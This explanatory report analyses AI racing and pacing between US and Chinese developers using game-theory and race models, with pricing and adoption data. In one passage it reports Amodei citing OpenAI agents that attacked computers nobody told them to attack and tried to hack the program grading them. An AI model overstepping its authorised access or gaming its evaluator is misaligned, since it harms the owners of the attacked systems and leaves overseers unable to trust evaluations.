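# Racing and mutual restraint in AI when rivals compete at different capability levels

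## What do models of racing and restraint describe?

An arms race is a contest in which each side builds up a capability largely because a rival is doing the same. Economists and political scientists have studied arms races since the early Cold War using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They began with nuclear weapons and have recently turned to artificial intelligence. In both cases, the central puzzle is why two rivals go ahead when both may be safer if both hold back. The usual model, in which two sides compete for the same thing, fits AI less well. A few American companies build the most capable systems, while Chinese companies follow some months behind and sell much cheaper systems or give them away.

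The frontier is the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached at a given time. The leader is the side whose best model is at the frontier, and the follower is the side whose best model is behind it. The capability gap is the distance between them, usually measured in months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China about six to seven months behind the United States in December 2026. A cheap model is one designed to be good enough at a low price. Its developer often also publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it.

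A pause stops the development of more capable models while existing ones stay in use. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, points out that ChatGPT would keep working as it does today. Pacing only slows development, so that safety work can keep up. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking a car and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto it, in a remark thezvi quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

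### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to help prepare for pacing by supporting an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools it would need. They did not ask for a slowdown now, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought essential to the letter's success. The first 1,171 signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers a few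 days later. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two strongest American developers, endorsed the letter as companies.

Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive went further. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and gave two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems now help to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. An extra year or two of alignment research, he thought, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

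1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

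Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that letting others watch is not slowing down. Only the second and third steps involve slowing down, and they depend on other people. Amodei held that American companies could slow only as far as their lead over China allowed. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

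Amodei's rivals agreed with him about pacing within a day or so. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too, and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected the call to slow down. In Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He left open the possibility of unspecified guardrails, and by November a White House accord had recommended steps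 similar to the first one Amodei proposed.

American and Chinese critics of pacing made much the same complaint, that whoever is ahead when the slowing starts may stay ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* described pacing as favoring established companies at the expense of newcomers. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quoted, saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back Chinese AI.

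### Three games about one dangerous system

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player likes each possible outcome. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by being the only one to change their choice. An equilibrium can still lead to an outcome that everyone dislikes.

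In a simple example with invented numbers, two sides, A and B, can each build a dangerous AI system or hold back. If neither builds, both get 0 points. If one side wins safely, it gains 10 points and the other loses 10. A side that builds alone can take its time, and runs a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that hits both sides. If both build, they hurry, which raises the risk to 15 percent, and each has an even chance of winning. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each side, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, so if C = 2, each side loses 20 points in a catastrophe.

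The expected payoffs now depend only on C. A lone builder gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10C, which is 9 − C, and the side that held back gets −9 − C. If both build, the expected gains from winning and losses from losing cancel, leaving each side with only the risk, −1.5C.

With C = 2 the result is a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −11, 7 |
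| **A builds** | 7, −11 | −3, −3 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (7 against 0) or builds (−3 against −11). The same is true for B, so both build and end up with −3 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners, each of whom gains by informing on the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the American companies, none of which could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI has written something like a best response into its rules. 80,000 Hours reported that in 2025 the company reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

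Now let both sides fear catastrophe more, with C = 12.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −21, −3 |
| **A builds** | −3, −21 | −18, −18 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, and each is tempted to chase a hare if he doubts the others. Each side still does best to build if the other builds (−18 against −21), but now does best to hold back if the other holds back (0 against −3). There are therefore two equilibria, a good one in which both hold back and a terrible one in which both build, and the players' expectations of each other determine which they reach. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least as likely as not to do so. At C = 10, A would need to be 80 percent sure. Two sides that both prefer mutual restraint, and would both keep to it, can therefore still race because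 they doubt each other.

The difference affects what a policy needs to do. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, wrote that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not exploit it. Strictly, that sounds more like a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the rival will hold back gives a company no reason to do the same; it just means that building yields 7 instead of −3. Only something that changes the payoffs helps, such as a penalty or a binding law. In a stag hunt, credible information that the rival will hold back may be enough. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason based on information for signing the July letter, saying that it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge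 is a game theory term for something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

What company leaders say is weak evidence of which of the two games they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, too, each player wants the other to slow down, so it has good reason to praise restraint in public. Giving evaluators access is better evidence, because it burdens the company and makes cheating harder to hide, though it is weaker evidence than slowing down would be.

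Both tables assume that the sides are alike. Suppose instead that C is 12 for A and 2 for B, perhaps because B thinks the danger is exaggerated.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −21, 7 |
| **A builds** | −3, −11 | −18, −3 |

B builds whatever A does. A would hold back if B did, but it knows B will build, so it builds too. Reassuring B about A's intentions doesn't help, because B's choice never depended on them. If A's C rises to 20, A holds back even while B builds, because building would give it −30 and holding back gives it −29. (In this example, a side always holds back when its C is above 18.) The column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reported a similar pattern in a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, who call the case in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints "Subversion". The columnist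 read Amodei's essay as a description of exactly that case. According to the column, Subversion ends in the model if the laggard comes to expect a greater loss from a catastrophe, but not if its chips are cut off.

### Racing for a prize and dividing one

A table with two choices leaves out time and degree, and researchers have put them back in two ways.

Race models describe which competitor finishes first and how much safety each one gives up in trying. If each side should do six months of safety work before switching on its system, and the follower is three months behind, the follower can win by skipping slightly more than three months of that work. A leader who expects this has a reason to skip some too, and may do so even if the follower would not have skipped any. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap and on what each side knows about it.

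Bargaining models start from the observation that contests are wasteful. Suppose that a prize is worth 100, that A has a 70 percent chance of winning a contest for it, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A can then expect 60 from a fight and B can expect 20. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80, and B the rest, is better for both than fighting, and the 20 points of room equal the combined losses they avoid. They may still fight because they disagree about the odds, or because they face a commitment problem, in which both would like the deal but one of them will later gain by breaking it and the other can see that coming. For instance, a follower that catches up during a slowdown may no longer accept the terms it accepted when it was behind. Amodei's conditions for a deal with China address this problem. As Kumari (2026) summarised them in *AI slow down*, an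 agreement needs either strong verification or a scope so narrow that a breach would not bring an existential military advantage.

Models of racing and restraint usually share three assumptions: there is one prize, there is one scale of capability that shows who is ahead and by how much, and the rivals want the same thing, even if they differ in strength or in how much they fear an accident. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is an example of the first assumption. The second is less certain than people imply when they describe the gap in months. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asked Amodei which capabilities a lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

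The third assumption is hard to apply to the Chinese case, because a company can do well without being first to anything. It can sell models that handle most of its customers' work at perhaps a fifth of the American price. If that is all the follower wants, the column in which B builds disappears from the tables, and A chooses between 0 and 9 − C. This is no longer a game, since A's payoff doesn't depend on what B does. A should build only if the prize is worth the risk, and "they will do it if we don't" is no longer a reason to build. It is then unclear whether the leader is in a race at all.

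A company that isn't racing a distant rival may still be racing those close to its own level. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other whatever Chinese companies do. But one government could hold both to the same rules by law, and Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. Two countries racing each other have no government above them that could do this. A follower's present business also doesn't settle what it would do if the frontier stopped moving, because a prize that had been out of reach might then become attainable. Trump's reason for refusing to slow down holds only if China is racing for the frontier, or would start to once the United States slowed down.

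## Is the side that is behind aiming at cheap models or at the frontier?

Trump's argument assumes that China wants what the United States wants. People who study Chinese AI disagree about that, partly because "China" can mean the government or the companies. The government writes mostly about getting useful AI into factories, offices and phones. The founders of several leading Chinese companies say they want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Cheap open-weight models serve both aims, so their success is poor evidence for either.

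### The case for a different race

In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* described the race to AGI between the US and China as a powerful but misleading story. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, developed this view in the institution's *China is running multiple AI races* in March 2026. He argued that American technology companies are betting enormous sums on AGI, while Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products.

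Efficiency means getting more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which runs only a small part of the network for each word. One model from the Chinese company MiniMax has 230 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion at a time, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. To win adoption, Chinese companies give models away and sell services around them. Chan reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. His examples of physical integration include robotaxis, humanoid robots and a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant operates apps by itself.

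Official policy also emphasizes adoption. The AI Plus plan, published in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, has headline targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet both targets without having the world's best model.

Adoption might also help the side that is behind improve its models. Luong describes two loops that reinforce each other. In the digital loop, free models attract users and developers, who improve the models, which attracts more users. In the physical loop, factories and robots running cheap models generate data about industrial work, which makes the next models better at it. American export controls on chips slow the digital loop but barely affect the physical one. If Luong is right, a country could stay behind on every benchmark and still build an advantage that the leader can't easily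 copy. So far this is mostly a forecast. Luong writes only that such data "may compound into advantages" and doesn't measure how much factory data has improved any model.

The state also works to make computing cheap. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, lists central control over where data centers go, a national network that lets companies use idle ones, and a program that moves heavy computing to western provinces with plentiful energy. Luong adds that some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. Osaji concludes that Beijing seeks dominance through widespread use rather than the most powerful model. But cheap electricity and shared data centers would help a country racing for the frontier just as much, so these policies don't show whether Beijing is aiming for widespread use or the frontier.

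### What the models cost and who uses them

In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis estimated how much several models cost to run on an average test in its benchmark, according to *DeepSeek's V4-Flash emerges as world's cheapest AI model to run*, a Reuters report published in Business Standard.

| Model | Developer | Cost per test | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek (China) | $0.03 | 50 |
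| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | $0.86 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | $1.86 | 59 or more |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | $3.15 | 59 or more |

The famous comparison is between the first row and the last, which differ in price by a factor of 105. Most of that difference has little to do with nationality. Kimi K3, the Chinese model closest to the frontier, costs about 29 times as much as V4-Flash. It is cheaper than its American rivals, but Fable 5 costs less than four times as much.

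The three-cent figure was also out of date within weeks. From mid-August, DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's price for a million output tokens from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times*. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Output made up most of the full benchmark run's $72 cost, judging by the prices and token counts in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*, so the new peak price implies roughly 15 cents per test, about a twentieth of Fable 5's cost. Meanwhile OpenAI had cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. At $1.20, Luna was now cheaper than V4-Flash at peak hours, as Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* noted. DeepSeek's next version, V4.1-Flash, matched Luna's price at peak hours and cost $0.60 off-peak, according to Franzen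 (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

The price difference remains large at the top of the range. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max at $4.50 per million output tokens, compared with $40 for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for OpenAI's mid-range GPT-6.2 Sol.

Developers have responded to these prices. OpenRouter, a platform that gives them access to models from many companies, publishes data on which models they use. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reported that in one week of October, Chinese models received about 48 percent of requests, against 40.3 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. The Chinese lead is wider when measured in tokens. In the week ending November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*,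 six of the nine most used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion. One DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion, nearly a third of the platform's total. These data are a poor guide to shares of the whole market because they exclude what customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and what people do in ChatGPT.

American companies still collect most of the money. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reported that in August Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of the nearly 30 kinds of task into which OpenRouter sorts its traffic. The gateway run by the web hosting company Vercel shows the same split, though its figures cover all open-weight models, not only Chinese ones. These models processed 56 percent of tokens in August but brought in 14 percent of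 spending, while Anthropic alone received 64 percent, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Based on these shares, customers paid almost eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

That is what one would expect if businesses send routine work to cheap models and their hardest problems to expensive ones. One user told The Business Times that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI was as good as Claude for about 70 percent of his daily work. But the open-weight share of spending is growing quickly. By Vercel's own count, it stayed under 4 percent from April to June and reached nearly 9 percent in July, before rising to 14 percent in August.

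### What Chinese companies say and build

DeepSeek, the company most closely associated with cheap AI, is aiming at AGI, according to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. He spoke to investors in July 2026, and Chinese media obtained a transcript. 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, reports him saying that AGI was the company's only main line of work and everything else was a by-product. He said that companies fighting over customers now were competing for small gains, and that larger ones would come later. He also said that he believed bigger models work better, and that DeepSeek had trained the largest its resources allowed rather than choosing a size. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* quotes him as saying that computing power was the company's biggest constraint, and that the gap with the United States came more from resources than from know-how.

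Other Chinese AI leaders have stated more ambitious goals. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap with AGI as a starting point and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as the final goal. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 to build AGI, and one of his milestones was a system that could keep improving itself without human input. Chan acknowledged Liang and Wu as exceptions to his account, but they are large exceptions because their companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, make the most widely used Chinese models.

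Founders have reasons to talk this way. Liang was raising money at a valuation of about $71 billion, and AGI appeals to investors more than thin margins on customer service do. The models these companies build are stronger evidence of their aims. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Lin William Cong, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told The Business Times that China's leading companies were scaling up to the limits of their hardware, which was "not the behaviour of an ecosystem content with cheap application diffusion". Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported at the time that Kimi K3 rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on important benchmarks. In August, only two Claude models ranked above it on the Vals Index, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

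In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that most of it rests on tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Familiarity with public tests may therefore explain some of the earlier closeness, although the new index also measures somewhat different skills. Google's best model scored 50, closer to Kimi than to Claude, yet few people would say that Google isn't trying to reach the frontier.

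The state's aims are less clear than its plans suggest. According to Chatham House, Beijing wants AI to stay under human control and resists the idea of systems that train themselves beyond it, though Yang described something close to that as a milestone. Yet public money supports the companies that want AGI. In May, The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly prioritizes AGI research over quick profits despite billions in funding* reported that a state-owned AI fund was expected to put about 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek, after Liang had told investors that AGI came before profit. The fund did invest. Officials who care most about adoption are therefore at least willing to fund a company's attempt to reach the frontier.

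Beijing has also made that attempt harder. Chan writes that when Washington relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry. Beijing would probably have allowed the imports if it expected AI to bring a decisive advantage within a year or two.

### Why a trailing developer publishes its weights

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) presents a model of the AI race in which a company can publish its weights and still be trying to win, even though publishing helps its rivals. Each developer in the model cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival.

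Let d be a developer's position if nobody opens their models, and rⱼ the position of rival j. Opening adds g to the developer's own position, because outsiders fix and extend the model and because a good reputation attracts researchers. It also adds sⱼ to rival j, who can study the model and build on it. The developer's payoff is

- d − max(rⱼ) if it stays closed, and
- d + g − max(rⱼ + sⱼ) if it opens.

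When everyone else is closed, opening is therefore worthwhile if g > max(rⱼ + sⱼ) − max(rⱼ). The right-hand side is how much the release raises the best rival's position.

This example uses the October scores as positions, with the leader at 58, a second American company at 57 and a Chinese follower at 46. The gains from opening are invented. If the follower opens, it gains 3 points and each American company gains 1, because each has little to learn from the follower. The follower's payoff rises from 46 − 58 = −12 to 49 − 59 = −10, so it opens. If the leader opens instead, it also gains 3, but the second American company gains 5 and the follower gains 8. The leader's payoff falls from 58 − 57 = 1 to 61 − 62 = −1, so it stays closed.

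Both companies want the same thing, and they choose differently only because one is ahead and the other is behind. For the follower, giving the model away is a way of racing. Liang gave his investors a similar explanation. He called openness the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size, and said that in return for the profit it gave up, the company gained goodwill, cohesion and a sense of achievement among the staff.

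The result depends on the leader gaining little from the release, which Mladenovic and colleagues assume rather than measure, and the assumption may not fully hold. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 popularized large mixture-of-experts designs and step-by-step reasoning in open models, and Luong reports that both are now standard in frontier models. The follower's payoff also leaves out every rival except the strongest. If a second Chinese company at 44 gained 6 points from the follower's release, it would reach 50 and overtake the follower, now at 49, but the follower's payoff would not change. In reality, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete for the same customers and investors, so being overtaken by one another would matter a great deal to them.

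The model predicts that as a follower gets closer to the front, its releases should become more useful to the leader, and at some point it should stop publishing them. If a follower at 57 gained 3 points by opening but gave the leader at 58 another 4, it would go from 1 point behind to 2. There are some signs of this. Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max to itself, and Moonshot had not yet released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis ranked it. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 when it was nearly level with the best American models, and Liang expects DeepSeek to keep its most advanced models open. The government may make the decision for these companies. Chatham House cites reports that agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their weights at all.

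### Cheap by choice, by constraint or for now

The follower's prices, downloads and open weights are therefore compatible with very different motives. Anyone modelling the race has to assume one of these motives, and that assumption determines how the follower will react to the leader's actions.

A follower that builds cheap models by choice values sales and widespread use, and would keep building them even if it had as many chips as it wanted. This description fits the AI Plus targets and the limits on H200 imports. It fits the Chinese government's published policy fairly well, but fits the stated aims of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba poorly.

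The follower may build cheap models because it lacks the resources to reach the frontier, even though it wants to. The difference in resources is large enough for this to be the reason. By Luong's figures for 2025, training xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI that year. China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion by one estimate, though by another China's total was $98 billion. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), export controls forced Chinese developers to engineer around scarcity from the start.

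But scarcity explains the efficient designs better than it explains the low prices. A company with too few servers and too many customers should charge more, and DeepSeek did so in August, saying it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". It also doesn't seem to have been selling at a loss before then. 华尔街见闻's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低* reported a gross margin above 50 percent, and Liang's rule was that a batch of servers should pay for itself in about ten months.

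The remaining possibility is that a follower is selling cheap models for now to gain users, revenue and experience, and means to move up to the frontier once it has enough of them. DeepSeek's price rise fits this too. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* thought the company might no longer need very low prices to attract customers. Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, also fits, as does Liang's watermelon.

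A company can focus on cheap models both because it lacks chips and because it has chosen to do so for now, and both reasons probably apply to DeepSeek. They differ in what would end that focus. A follower that lacks chips would change course once it had more, and until then it is already moving as fast as it can, whatever the leader does. A follower that has chosen cheap models for now can decide when to change course, and may do so earlier if the frontier comes within reach. Liang told investors that DeepSeek intends to build large computing clusters of its own, and how it uses them will help test which reason matters more. Using them mainly to serve more customers at low prices would suggest that the focus on cheap models was more of a choice than he admits, while using them to train a much larger model would suggest that he meant what he said.

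## What do the classic race models say about a leader and a follower?

The oldest mathematical model of an arms race consists of little else but the way each side responds to the other.

### Two sides that react to each other

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson devised this model after the First World War. Two countries have armaments x and y, which change over time. In the notation of *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, the rates of change are

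- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts, out of fear, to the other's armaments. The numbers a and b measure how much the fatigue and expense of keeping up arms slow the buildup. The constants g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms. For AI, x and y could be what the leader and the follower spend on building more capable models.

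Setting both rates of change to zero gives the levels at which the two sides settle:

- x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)
- y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

In Richardson's arms race model, each side raises its spending in response to its rival's, at rates k and l, and is held back by the burden of its own, at rates a and b. Spending settles at an equilibrium only if ab is greater than kl. Otherwise each round of increases provokes a bigger one, and spending grows without limit.

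Let a, b, g and h all be 1, and let k and l be 0.8. Each side would spend 1 if it were alone, and adds 0.8 for every unit the other spends. Each side's spending rises from 1 to 1.8 after the first reaction, to 2.44 after the second, and eventually settles at 5. Each spends four of those five units only because of its rival. If the follower becomes much less responsive to the leader, so that l falls to 0.2, the leader settles at about 2.1 and the follower at about 1.4. The leader is as nervous and as ambitious as before, but its spending has more than halved because the follower is spending less.

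This works only if the leader reacts to what the follower does. If the leader keeps believing that the follower spends 5, it will keep spending 5 itself (0.8 × 5 + 1), while the follower settles at 2. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) describes a similar case from the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while they had 40. But they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, most of them after discovering the mistake, so a program that starts from fear of a rival's effort can continue for other reasons.

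The countries in Richardson's model respond to each other roughly as a thermostat responds to temperature, without making choices or trying to reach a finish line.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses an amount of safety work, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how much safety work the losers did.

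Each team values a safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, or how much more the team values its own safe win than a rival's. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity and write it as e. A rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster when W is 1, while a team with W at 0 doesn't care who wins, as long as the win is safe.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader does an amount s of safety work, the follower can still overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − W)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − W)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/W. If Δ is at least as large as W, the leader can therefore choose complete safety without being overtaken. Otherwise,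 it can do at most Δ/W of safety work, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/W.

For example, suppose that complete safety work would delay a team by a year, and that each month of that work removes the same amount of risk.

| Leader's gap | Risk of disaster if W = 1 | Risk of disaster if W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

The percentages aren't forecasts, but comparing the columns is useful. If W is 1, the model supports Amodei's view that the American companies' lead over China limits how far they can slow down. If W is 0.5, a leader six months ahead can do twelve months of safety work and still finish first, because the follower minds losing less and prefers to do six months of its own. Making both sides less afraid of losing therefore has the same effect on safety as lengthening the lead.

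Nobody knows in advance how large the gap will be, so Armstrong and colleagues also drew each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners does. Their formulas give these risks for two teams with W at 1:

| μ | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
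| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Here, the risk is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which can happen even when both teams are strong. The effect depends on W and can reverse. If W and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

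Adding teams usually increases the danger. With μ at 2 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, mostly because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams would be. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is very large, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of five is seldom weak.

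### Why a follower gives up

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams give up only safety by racing, so a follower with no real chance of winning stays in the race and the leader has to allow for it. Training frontier models, however, is extremely expensive, and economists who study patent races have shown that a follower behaves quite differently when it has to pay for every step.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms pursuing a patent that is worth the cost for one firm but not for two. A firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, so whichever starts first stays ahead for as long as it keeps working. The leader will therefore be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even if its rival never quits, and from then on the rival can't drive it out. The follower can foresee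 this from the start, so it drops out at once, however small the lead, even though discovery is partly luck and it might have won.

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes a simpler race. Two players take turns. On each turn a player can stand still at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The first to finish wins a prize. Suppose the prize is worth 6.5, the leader is two steps from the finish, and the follower is three steps away. The leader takes one step. Whether the follower then takes one step or two, the leader will finish on its next turn, so the follower does best to stand still. Because the leader knows this, it can take one step at a time and spend 2 in total, instead of spending 4 to take both steps at once.

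Osborne's race is a simplified version of one in Harris and Vickers' *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). They found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that competition can change its behavior only in the first stage. Which player wins depends on how far each has to go, how much each values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each makes progress. Osborne leaves a case with unequal valuations as an exercise. If the prize is worth 6.5 to one player and 4.5 to the other, and both start four steps away, the player with the higher valuation wins by advancing one step at a time. This holds even if the other moves first, because the other would have to spend 6 to secure a prize worth 4.5. If both valued the prize at 6.5, whoever moved first would win. A side that cares less about the frontier can therefore be discouraged from racing even before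 it falls behind.

The leader can go slowly only because it could speed up if it had to. In another of Osborne's exercises, both players are three steps away and the one who moves first can spend no more than 3 in total, which is exactly what three single steps cost. If the rival moves up, the first player needs to take two steps at once, which would bring its spending to 5. The rival knows the first player can't do this, so it moves up and wins. A leading AI company that slowed down would need to keep the chips and staff to speed up again, or its lead would protect it much less than it seemed to.

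Followers don't always give up, which Fudenberg and colleagues explain by the possibility of leapfrogging. If research goes in stages, a follower may get lucky in an early stage and come out ahead. It may also catch up before the leader notices and can respond. In their version with delayed information, each firm takes one cheap step or two expensive ones per period and sees only afterwards what the other did. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader goes back to taking one step per period. A follower one step behind sometimes tries to catch up, so the leader sometimes has to take two. When the firms are level, both take two steps per period, at least near the end.

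If the prize is 20, and a firm can take one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at once at a cost of 3, level firms run, taking two steps at a time, for the last six steps. With four steps left, each can expect to gain 4 after costs, or 8 between them, while a firm on its own would gain 16. Doubling the prize to 40 makes level firms run for the last twelve steps, but a follower two steps behind still stays out of the race. In this model, persuading everyone that AI is worth more would intensify the race among companies that are close together, but would not bring a distant one back into it.

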